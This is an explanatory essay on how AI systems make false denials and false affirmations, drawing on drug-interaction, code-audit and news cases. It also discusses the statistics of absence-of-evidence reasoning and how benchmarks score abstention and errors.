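# False denials and false affirmations by AI systems

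## What counts as a false denial

An AI system makes a false denial when it wrongly states that something does not exist, did not happen or is not true. The opposite error, a false affirmation, is wrongly stating that something exists, happened or is true. Medicine has long counted these errors separately, as false negatives and false positives, because a missed illness and a false alarm affect different people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make the same kind of judgments about drugs, software and the news. Because they do so in ordinary sentences, it takes some care to tell which error a sentence contains, or whether it contains a judgment at all.

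The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (2023) reported in *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* that pharmacists at Long Island University put 39 real questions about medicines to the free version of ChatGPT. One question was whether the Covid-19 antiviral Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, a blood-pressure drug. ChatGPT answered that there were no reported interactions, but the combination can lower blood pressure too far. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* found that newer models still missed interactions of the most serious class in 24 to 30% of cases and reported some interactions that do not exist.

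In the second case, from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave several small models code from the OpenBSD operating system in April 2026 that contains a 27-year-old security flaw. One of them, Qwen3 32B, answered "No exploitation vector exists" and called the code "robust to such scenarios". The third case came hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Asked about the raid, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026).

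In a follow-up, Fort also found false affirmations, so such cases alone don't show that AI systems deny too much. After a reader objected, Fort gave six models the broken and repaired versions of a function from FreeBSD, another operating system, three times each. All six found the flaw in the broken version every time. On the repaired version, three models reported a flaw in every run, and only one was right every time. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the faulty OpenBSD code sound, wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD code in one of three runs.

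### Content and grammar

An absence claim is any statement that something is not there, whatever its grammar. "The code is robust" is an absence claim because it means that no input exists that makes the code do something harmful. "These drugs are safe together" is another. The philosopher Colin McGinn observes in *Essentially Negative Concepts* that a sentence without an explicit "not" can express a thoroughly negative proposition. A sentence can also contain a negation without denying anything, as in "If the code has no flaw, release it."

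The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) recounts how the logician Gottlob Frege listed sentences including "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever", "Christ is mortal" and "Christ does not live forever", and asked which expressed affirmative thoughts and which expressed negative ones. Frege thought logic did not need the distinction. If he was right, any error could be classed as either a false denial or a false affirmation, depending on how it was worded.

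The solution is to define the target of the search before classifying the answers. A pharmacist looks for interactions, an auditor for flaws, a reporter for an event. A denial is then any statement that the target is absent. The choice of target is not quite arbitrary, because a single checkable instance, called a witness, can prove that something exists but not that it is absent. For example, a reproducible crash proves that a program is faulty, but no single run can prove that it is sound. Some questions, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails, lack this asymmetry, and for those the label "false denial" is only a convention.

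This matters for measurement because many tests of language models ask yes-or-no questions. "No" is an absence claim in reply to "Is this code vulnerable?" and an existence claim in reply to "Is this code secure?". A model with a negative bias, meaning that it answers "No" more often than the facts or its own knowledge warrant, would miss vulnerabilities under the first wording and raise false alarms under the second. An experimenter who uses only one wording cannot tell whether a model is biased toward answering "No" or tends to miss vulnerabilities.

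### Abstention, refusal and silence

A system that answers "I don't know" has abstained. It has given no verdict, so it cannot have given a false one, even if the reply is unhelpful. The research literature often defines abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and lists five kinds of wording that express it. These include saying that the model is ignorant or uncertain, saying that it cannot assist, and giving a reply that "refutes the query". The last of these does not count as abstention here, because refuting a question's premise makes a claim about the world.

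*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where a model declines because an answer could do harm, from abstention, where it has no sound basis for an answer. False denials also need to be distinguished from abstention, because they can be mistaken for it. The researchers altered the internal activations of three models to induce abstention, then asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra. One altered model replied that "There is no record of any famous historical figure" who did so, and another that "The answer is no one." Both replies are false denials, though the paper gives them as examples of abstention. When the researchers pushed a model towards safety refusal instead, it replied "I can't provide information on that", which makes no claim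 about any historical figure. Because the researchers induced these replies, they don't show how often an unaltered model would produce them.

The same thing could happen on a larger scale, because researchers commonly use a second language model to sort the answers. The instructions for such a judge in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) give "I don't know" as an example of abstention and also count "pointing out the issues in the user's questions". *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the official judge instructions of AbstentionBench, a benchmark of whether models abstain when they should. These instructions open with the same words and allow the judge to output only "Yes" or "No". Pointing out a premise that really is false is a correct denial, and calling it abstention does little harm. But if the premise is true, the same sentence is a false denial, and a judge following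 these instructions may well count it as abstention. AbstentionBench has a separate judge of correctness for questions with an answer, which should catch the error, but it records only "incorrect", not whether the answer was a false denial or a false affirmation.

Leaving an interaction off a list of a drug's interactions is not the same as denying it, and publishers of reference works are careful about this distinction. The Medical Letter's *Drug Interactions* carries a warning that two drugs may interact even if the work has no listing for them. When a Drugs.com *Drug Interaction Report* has no hits for a pair, it states that none were "found" and adds that "this does not necessarily mean no drug interactions exist". Plumb's, a veterinary reference, uses a separate "No data" label. *What does "No data" mean in the drug interaction checker classifications?* explains that either the Plumb's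 team has not yet evaluated the combination or there is no data on it. The label is in effect an abstention, and it keeps readers from mistaking an unexamined pair for a harmless one.

Such distinctions are quickly lost in retelling. According to the pharmacists, ChatGPT said that no interactions between Paxlovid and verapamil had been reported. KSL's *ChatGPT struggles to answer medical questions, new research finds* reports the answer as saying that taking the two together would cause no adverse effects. A patient would probably have read it that way too. Of the 29 answers the pharmacists judged unsatisfactory, 11 did not directly address the question, 10 were inaccurate and 12 were incomplete, with some overlap. Outright false denials belong among the inaccurate answers, since an incomplete answer may only have left something out.

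### Counting both errors

To count errors one needs something to count against. The usual name for the database, expert panel or test that a study treats as the right answer was once "gold standard". Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, prefers "reference standard", since these yardsticks have faults of their own. With a reference standard in hand, every verdict falls into one of four cells, here with drug interactions as the target:

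| | Interaction exists | No interaction exists |
|---|---|---|
| System reports an interaction | *a*: correct affirmation | *b*: false affirmation |
| System denies an interaction | *c*: false denial | *d*: correct denial |

Four measures come out of the table. Two of them run down the columns, starting from the facts:

- Sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of real interactions that the system reports.
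- Specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*), the share of harmless pairs that the system correctly reports as harmless.

The other two run along the rows, starting from the system's answers:

- Positive predictive value = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of "yes" answers that are right.
- Negative predictive value = *d* / (*c* + *d*), the share of "no" answers that are right.

If a system must answer "yes" or "no" every time, its rate of false denials is one minus its sensitivity, and its rate of false affirmations is one minus its specificity. This does not hold for open-ended answers. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on a part of the Linux kernel with a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, a sensitivity of 8%. It missed the flaw in the other 92, but concluded that the code had no bug in only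 66. There were also 28 reports of bugs that did not exist, which are false affirmations that fail to mention the real bug. Heelan had instructed the model to prefer reporting nothing to reporting a false positive, which may have made denials more likely, but Heelan says nobody had yet tested whether the instruction had any effect.

Trevethan's main concern is that people mistake the column measures for the row measures. Most dogs have four legs, and it does not follow that an animal with four legs is probably a dog. In the same way, a system may correctly clear 98% of harmless pairs without its "no" being right 98% of the time, because its "no" answers also include the interactions it missed. Someone who has just read "no interaction exists" wants the negative predictive value. That figure depends on prevalence, the share of real cases among all the cases examined. Writing *p* for prevalence:

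Negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) / [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

Sensitivity and specificity are generally stable for a given test, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, but both predictive values change with prevalence. A negative predictive value measured in one hospital or codebase therefore does not apply to another where real cases are more common.

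### The system that always answers "no"

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drug pairs interact, and that a system answers "no" to every one. It is right about the 950 harmless pairs, so its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 95%. Its negative predictive value is also 95%, because all its answers are "no". Its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero because it misses every interaction. With these values, the formula above reduces to 1 − *p*, so the reliability of the system's "no" depends only on how rare interactions are. If one pair in a thousand interacted, its "no" would be right 99.9% of the time.

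*TRIAGE* includes a worked example of a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87.5%. For contrast, we can apply that test and a system that always answers "yes" to the same 1,000 pairs.

| | Always "no" | Test with 80% sensitivity, 87.5% specificity | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions found, of 50 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| False affirmations, of 950 | 0 | about 119 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 87% | 5% |
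| Negative predictive value | 95% | 98.8% | undefined |
| Positive predictive value | undefined | 25% | 5% |

The system that finds nothing has a higher accuracy than the test that finds four in five interactions. The negative predictive value ranks the two correctly, but the gap is under four percentage points and would be easy to overlook. Whether finding 40 interactions justifies 119 needless warnings depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and accuracy gives both kinds the same weight.

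Real tests come close to the extreme. Trevethan's collection of published figures includes a test for carpal tunnel syndrome with a sensitivity of 5%, a specificity of 98% and a negative predictive value of 96%. The problem is also much older than AI. Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996) describes how J. P. Finley announced in 1884 that more than 95% of a set of experimental tornado forecasts had proved correct. His figure counted every correct forecast of no tornado, and critics responded within months. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, rescores the forecasts with measures that give less credit for the easy cases. They score 52% on one of these measures, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A forecaster who always answers "no", or always answers "yes", scores zero on it.

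A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show whether AI systems make false denials and false affirmations equally often. Finding out requires testing cases of both kinds and counting each error separately. Whether benchmarks score the two errors equally and whether developers train equally against both are separate questions. People who read the answers may not notice both errors equally well either. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that language models auditing code disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances that a safety check was in place.

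## When failing to find something justifies saying it is not there

People who say that something is absent usually have only a search that found nothing, as when an auditor finds no flaws in a program. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that a real search that finds nothing is nearly always some evidence of absence. How strong that evidence is depends on how good the search was. Stephens therefore considers the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" false in most such cases, and quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, using it in 2002 about the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets.

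### What an empty search is worth

Suppose that an auditor, before looking, puts the chance that a program contains a certain flaw at *p*. If the flaw is there, the search finds it with probability *s*, its sensitivity. Suppose too that the search raises no false alarms. An empty result can then come about in two ways:

- The flaw exists and the search misses it. The probability of this is *p* × (1 − *s*).
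- The flaw does not exist, so there is nothing to find. The probability of this is 1 − *p*.

Dividing the probability of a miss by the total probability of an empty result gives the chance that the flaw exists after all:

P(exists, given an empty search) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

This is one minus the negative predictive value, with specificity set to 100%.

If 200 of 1,000 programs have the flaw, *p* is 20%. A search with a sensitivity of 90% misses 20 of the 200. It finds nothing in those 20 or in the 800 programs without the flaw, so the chance that one of these 820 programs has the flaw is 20 in 820, or about 2.4%. A search with a sensitivity of 20% misses 160, so the chance is 160 in 960, or about 16.7%. Both auditors could truthfully write "we found no flaw", but the first has much stronger evidence that the flaw is absent.

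An empty search multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance that the search would find it if it existed. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 40 after a search with a 90% chance of finding it, and 1 to 5 after one with a 20% chance. Repeating a poor search helps if the misses are independent of one another, and eleven searches at 20% then do slightly more than one at 90%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Heelan's runs of o3 found a known Linux flaw 8% of the time, and at that rate the chance of 100 independent runs all missing it would be about 1 in 4,000. But if the model never recognises some other kind of flaw, even 100 empty runs are no evidence that a flaw of that kind is absent.

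Stephens shows that an empty search lowers the probability that a thing exists whenever the searcher was more likely to find evidence if it existed than if it did not. Someone who never looks for bear tracks around a cabin does not meet this condition, because they will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Someone who looks, but whose friend covers up any tracks first, does not meet it either. In both cases *s* is zero, so the formula leaves *p* unchanged.

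Most real cases lie between the two extremes. As Stephens notes, the philosopher Elliott Sober applied the same probabilistic approach to missing fossils in 2009. Few organisms leave fossils, so failing to find an intermediate form between two species is weak evidence against their common ancestry, while finding one is strong evidence for it. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past do treat missing evidence as evidence of absence, even though they typically had little reason to expect to find any. Brewer defends the practice because it helps them investigate related hypotheses. That may be a good reason to adopt an absence claim as a working assumption, but it doesn't make the claim more probable, which is what matters to a patient asking about two drugs.

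### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy to conclude that something is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. The name for this, the argument from ignorance, goes back to John Locke. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that the textbook examples are "not unsound but simply weak". Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two such arguments: "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" and "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". The drug argument is respectable if researchers have tested the drug properly. The ghost argument is poor, they say, because our tests are bad at detecting ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

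Other writers say that the ghost argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof onto the doubter. Hahn and colleagues answer that this names the fault without explaining it. If a search that finds nothing can be a good reason, someone who offers one has met the burden, and we still need to know why this search was not good enough.

In one of their experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues containing such arguments and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments that something was so scored 4.53 on average, and arguments that it was not so scored 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference, with claims from a reliable source scoring 5.58 and claims from an unreliable one 3.21. But in the negative dialogues, a source said outright that something was not the case, rather than failing to mention it.

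A second experiment, with 72 students, did test silence as evidence. The students judged, for example, whether a train stops at a station that the timetable leaves out, or whether a secret treaty exists if newspapers have not reported one. They always found silence less convincing than an explicit positive statement, but the size of the gap varied with the topic. The formula predicts this variation, since a timetable is much more likely to mention a stop than a newspaper is to mention a secret treaty.

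### "No evidence of effect"

Medical trials often fail to find a significant difference between two treatments, and researchers often call these trials "negative". By convention, a difference is significant if one that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to the word "negative" because most trials are too small to detect the differences researchers are looking for. They cite a review of 71 "negative" trials from the late 1970s. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments.

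In one trial, researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800. If the difference they were looking for was real, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. Two identical treatments would also produce a "significant" difference about 5% of the time. A non-significant result was therefore about as likely whether or not the difference was real, so it was almost no evidence against that difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

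Such mistakes can lead to deaths. Of 24 trials that tested clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after heart attacks, only five found a statistically significant benefit, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the many inconclusive trials for doctors' long delay in recognizing the treatment's value.

The sentence "there is no evidence of an interaction" is literally true of two drugs that nobody has ever studied together. Altman and Bland suggest that anyone who hears "there is no evidence that A causes B" should first ask whether there is any information at all. Cummings (2015) examined such statements about public health subjects including mad cow disease, genetically modified food and breast implants, and found that officials and others generally used them to discount a risk.

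### The rule of three

When researchers have watched for an event and never seen it, they can at least put an upper limit on how common it is. If an operation causes a certain injury with probability *r*, the chance of no injury in *n* independent operations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest *r* that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

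The rule of three says that after no events in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The approximation is good for *n* above 30 and tolerable below that. For 20 patients with no events, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the report. To support the claim that an injury affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, surgeons would need about 3,000 operations without one.

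The limit holds only if the cases resemble the ones the claim is about and someone could have noticed the event. If observers would catch only half of the injuries, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

The rule also ignores prior knowledge, such as results from similar operations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises it for this and warns that a cautious upper limit can cause problems in later calculations. After 100 operations without an injury, the limit is 3%, but a hospital that plans for three injuries in the next hundred would be treating the highest plausible rate as the likely one.

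### Timetables and databases

In some records, a missing entry counts as a denial. If an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the clerk concludes that there is no such flight. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) called this the closed-world assumption. A system that makes this assumption treats anything it cannot derive from its database as false, whereas under the open-world assumption it treats it as unknown.

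Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, three students and a database of four entries recording who teaches whom. Asked who does not teach student B, a system that makes the closed-world assumption names the two teachers with no entry for B. Under the open-world assumption, it can name nobody, because no entry states that a teacher does not teach B. To answer such questions about all three students, it would also need the eight negative facts. Negative facts outnumber positive ones by far more in larger domains, so people who build databases usually leave them out. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, and if a reference work listed every harmless pair, most of its entries would be of little use to readers.

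A system can safely treat a missing entry as "no" only if, in Reiter's words, "There are no gaps in our knowledge." An airline's database of its own flights can be complete because the airline decides which flights it operates. Drug interactions have to be discovered, so a database of them may have gaps. Drugs.com does not make the closed-world assumption, and warns that an empty result does not mean there are no interactions. Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, calls it equally reasonable to read a database with or without this assumption, so the user has to know which reading applies. Developers make the same assumption when they treat unlabelled examples in training data as negatives.

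Assuming that whatever a system cannot derive is false can even produce contradictions. Suppose a patient's record states that one of two drugs caused a rash, but not which. The system cannot derive that the first drug caused it, so it concludes that the first drug did not. It concludes the same about the second drug, and the two conclusions together contradict the record. Reiter shows that this cannot happen in a consistent database without such either-or facts.

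Completeness is usually a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether a colleague named Smith is coming, and being told that Smith hasn't declined. This implies that Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but is uninformative if nobody has. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance that the organiser would have a refusal from Smith if Smith were not coming. That chance is the sensitivity *s* again, and the closed-world assumption amounts to setting it at 100%.

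### "If that were true, I would have heard"

People reason the same way about news. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whose chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) is named after this inference, gives a good and a bad example of it in an article for the Illinois Times. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume it is still standing. But when Goldberg mentioned the large fall in extreme world poverty over two decades, a friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it. The fall was real but had attracted little coverage.

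Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list the names of Goldberg's five conditions for such reasoning to yield knowledge. In plain terms, they are roughly these:

- **Source existence:** somebody covers the topic.
- **Reliable coverage:** that source would find out and report it.
- **Sufficient interval:** enough time has passed for the report to appear.
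- **Silence:** no report has in fact arrived.
- **Receptivity:** a report would have reached the person.

Even a large and careful press does not cover everything. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, imagines a video claiming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than 2.5 to 4. A viewer can't dismiss the claim because the news hasn't reported it, since such a small revision would not make the news. Nor would a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Levy thinks that inferring a claim is false from the lack of coverage works for the broad outlines of science that bear on public policy. This inference also lets people dismiss a surprising claim without hearing the argument for it, so a mistake about coverage can be hard to correct.

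Events after a language model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, fail the condition of a sufficient interval. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" about the capture of Maduro only hours after the raid, so its training data would have contained no report of the capture whether or not it had happened. In the formula, *s* is zero, so the absence of reports was no evidence either way, which left only the prior probability. Captures of presidents are rare, which favours a "no". But people seldom ask about a dramatic event that nobody has reported, so the question itself was some evidence that it had happened. Nothing shows that ChatGPT based its denial on the absence of reports, but that would have been a bad reason for it.

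A model with web search has a more recent source, though the search engine still needs time to index the story. Receptivity can fail too, if a model cannot recall something that its training data contained. According to Levy, a person whose sources have failed may not notice any difference. A cutoff should be among the easier failures to catch, since that only requires comparing two dates. There is no such simple check for a drug that few documents mention.

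### One witness or every case

A single example can prove that something exists, but proving that nothing of the kind exists means ruling out every candidate. This is easy when there are few candidates, which is why one look is enough to establish that there is no milk in the fridge. It becomes hard when there are too many candidates to check, or no complete list of them.

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra describes a university computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a tiny sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

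If an engineer tries a million randomly chosen multiplications and all are correct, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about three in a million of all possible multiplications are wrong. That still allows for up to about 54 billion wrong products. This may not matter to someone who multiplies numbers at random, but an attacker looking for a flaw in a program chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works.

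*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's remark is too strong. If a function accepts only a few inputs, testers can prove it correct by trying them all. They can also narrow the claim to the inputs they have tested, for example that a program works for any date within 10,000 years of today.

The other way to justify saying that something is not there is to prove it. No even number above 2 is prime, because 2 divides all of them, so nobody needs to check them one by one. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason similarly from a program's structure instead of treating the program as a black box. *Structured programming* concludes that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. Such a proof can cover every input at once, but it rules out only what its author thought to specify.

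### Is the difference only one of wording?

If Frege was right that logic does not need to distinguish affirmative from negative thoughts, it seems arbitrary to ask whether AI systems make false denials or false affirmations more often. For example, someone who denies that two drugs interact is also affirming that they are safe together.

If a study treats safety as the positive result instead of interaction, sensitivity and specificity swap, as do the two predictive values, but the number of errors stays the same. Bayes' theorem, from which the empty-search formula follows, applies equally to a claim and its negation. A model that judges code more accurately under one wording of the question than the other has a fault, because the facts about the code are the same.

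Positive claims are also not always easier to prove than negative ones. To prove "There is a program without flaws" by offering a particular program, one must show that no input makes it fail. Keeping the target fixed, as the previous section did, prevents these changes in wording from hiding four real differences.

Whether failing to find something justifies saying it is not there depends partly on the scope of the search. An auditor can show that a program has a flaw with a single input, but showing that it has none requires accounting for every input, however the auditor words the verdict.

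Affirmations and denials also differ in how easily someone else can check them. A colleague can run a supposed crash and see whether it happens. If people check every reported crash this way, they will catch the false ones, so it is reasonable for the formula to assume no false alarms. A false denial gives a colleague nothing comparable to run. Auditors can make a denial easier to assess by stating where they looked and how many deliberately planted flaws they found. Planting flaws also helps them estimate how many real ones remain undiscovered. Even with this information, a colleague can check only how good the search was.

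Prevalence also matters, and it often favours the denial. Hahn and colleagues calculate that if the target is as likely to exist as not, a "yes" deserves more trust than a "no" when specificity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 100%. They describe this as common in practice. For example, if a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, its "yes" is right 94% of the time and its "no" 83%. But if only 5% of cases are real, which is the same as saying that 95% are "safe", the "yes" is right 46% of the time and the "no" 99%.

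Finally, the two errors can do different amounts of harm. Let *m* be the cost of a false denial and *f* the cost of a false affirmation. If a system must answer one way or the other, and the chance that the thing exists is *q*, then a denial has the lower expected cost when:

*q* < *f* / (*f* + *m*)

If missing a flaw is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an auditor is justified in saying there is no flaw only when the chance of one is below about 4.8%. The auditor whose search had a sensitivity of 90% may say so, because the remaining chance is 2.4%, but the auditor whose search had a sensitivity of 20% may not, because the remaining chance is 16.7%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The chance of a flaw was only 20% before the search, so either auditor could then have said "no flaw" without looking at the code.

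The harm a wrong conclusion would do may also explain why some arguments from ignorance seem sound even when the search was poor. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some are cogent even though the truth might not have come to light. Acquittal for lack of proof might be an example. A court acquits because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, and the acquittal does not establish that the defendant is innocent. In medicine, missing a real danger can be the worse mistake, and Altman and Bland question whether a lack of evidence for a health risk justifies doing nothing about it.

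## How benchmarks score negative answers

Developers use benchmarks, sets of questions with a scoring rule, to compare language models and choose training methods. The scoring rule therefore influences which errors they work hardest to remove. If missing a real drug interaction is 20 times as bad as reporting one that does not exist, a rule that penalises both errors equally can favour the more dangerous model. Many popular benchmarks penalise neither error, giving a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know".

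### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring rules help to explain why language models still produce hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods.

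The researchers, three of whom work or have worked for OpenAI, examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors and a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user. "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4.

Their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the rule matters. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions, with a penalty for each wrong answer.

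| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini scores lower than o4-mini on accuracy alone, although o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the benchmark deducts more than about 0.08 points per error.

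Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. An answer with a chance *c* of being right then has an expected score of *c* − (1 − *c*)*L*, which is above zero when:

*c* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

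The examiner can make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold *t* by setting the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, to *t* / (1 − *t*). A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% a penalty of 9. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it under the 75% threshold, where it would expect to gain 0.2 points, but abstain under the 90% threshold, where it would expect to lose a full point by answering.

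When the instructions said that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and scored higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. It could answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but its frequent abstentions had lowered its earlier score.

In a second experiment, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the penalty for wrong answers was stated, the method raised every model's score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining has no benefit, the researchers used a variant that picked the better of the two answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable,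 because models can abstain when uncertain.

### One penalty for two kinds of error

The penalty *L* is the same for a wrong "no" as for a wrong "yes". If *q* is the chance that something exists, a model following the rule should answer "yes" when *q* is above the threshold *t*, "no" when *q* is below 1 − *t*, and abstain in between. If *t* is 90%, it should answer "yes" above 90% and "no" below 10%.

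Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors do more harm than others. In their example, overestimating how much weight a lift can carry is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. They leave such differences out of their scores and describe the division into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple. They argue that harm depends on the situation and is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a stated penalty is at least unambiguous.

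Under the cost-sensitive rule from the previous section, denying a claim is better than affirming it when the chance that it is true is below a threshold. That threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalties for false denials and false affirmations, so if the penalties are equal, it stays at 50% however large they are. Raising a single penalty for both errors makes a model abstain more, but does not make it more careful about denying than about affirming.

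An open rubric could state separate penalties of *Y* points for a wrong "yes" and *N* points for a wrong "no", with a right answer still earning 1 point and abstaining 0. Then "yes" has a higher expected score than abstaining when *q* > *Y* / (1 + *Y*), and "no" does when *q* < 1 / (1 + *N*). If *Y* is 1 and *N* is 20, a model should affirm when *q* is above 50%, deny when it is below 4.8%, and otherwise abstain.

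The auditors from the previous section illustrate the difference. One in five programs has a certain flaw. The first auditor has done a search with a 90% chance of finding the flaw if it is there, the second has done one with a 20% chance, and the third has not opened the code. The table gives each auditor's expected score for saying "there is no flaw" after finding nothing.

| | Chance that the flaw exists | Every error costs 3 | A wrong "no" costs 20 |
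|---|---|---|---|
| Good search | 2.4% | +0.90 | +0.49 |
| Poor search | 16.7% | +0.33 | −2.50 |
| No search | 20% | +0.20 | −3.20 |

Under the single penalty, even an auditor who has not looked at the code should expect to gain by declaring it free of the flaw. A single penalty of 20 would prevent that, but it would also discourage auditors from reporting a suspected flaw unless they were at least about 95% sure of it. That would be a bad tradeoff if a colleague can easily check a suspected flaw by running the code.

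Kalai and colleagues also mention a harder test, which would hide the penalties from the model and check whether it can judge how serious an error would be. They add that assessing the different harms would be difficult. Such a test would be closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident they want it to be.

### Balanced yes-or-no questions

The most direct way to count both errors is to ask about equal numbers of things that are present and things that are absent. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its benchmark, POPE, has 500 photographs with six questions each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the objects are present. The absent ones are chosen at random, because they are common in the whole collection, or because they often appear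 alongside something in the photograph. The last group is the hardest, since a dining table, for example, can lead a model to answer that there is a chair.

A model that always answers "no" gets half the questions right, and so does one that always answers "yes". But the main measure in POPE is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. In the letters of the table in the first section:

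F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

Correct denials, *d*, do not appear in the formula. Always answering "yes" therefore scores 66.7% and always answering "no" scores zero, although neither requires looking at the picture. The formula is an odd choice for a benchmark meant to catch models that invent objects, because it rewards a model that affirms everything.

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in two of the three sets and scored 66.7%. On the hardest set, MiniGPT-4 scored only 71.4%, although it could tell some present objects from absent ones. Li and colleagues also reported the share of "yes" answers, which revealed a bias toward "yes" in three of their five models, which gave that answer at least 95% of the time.

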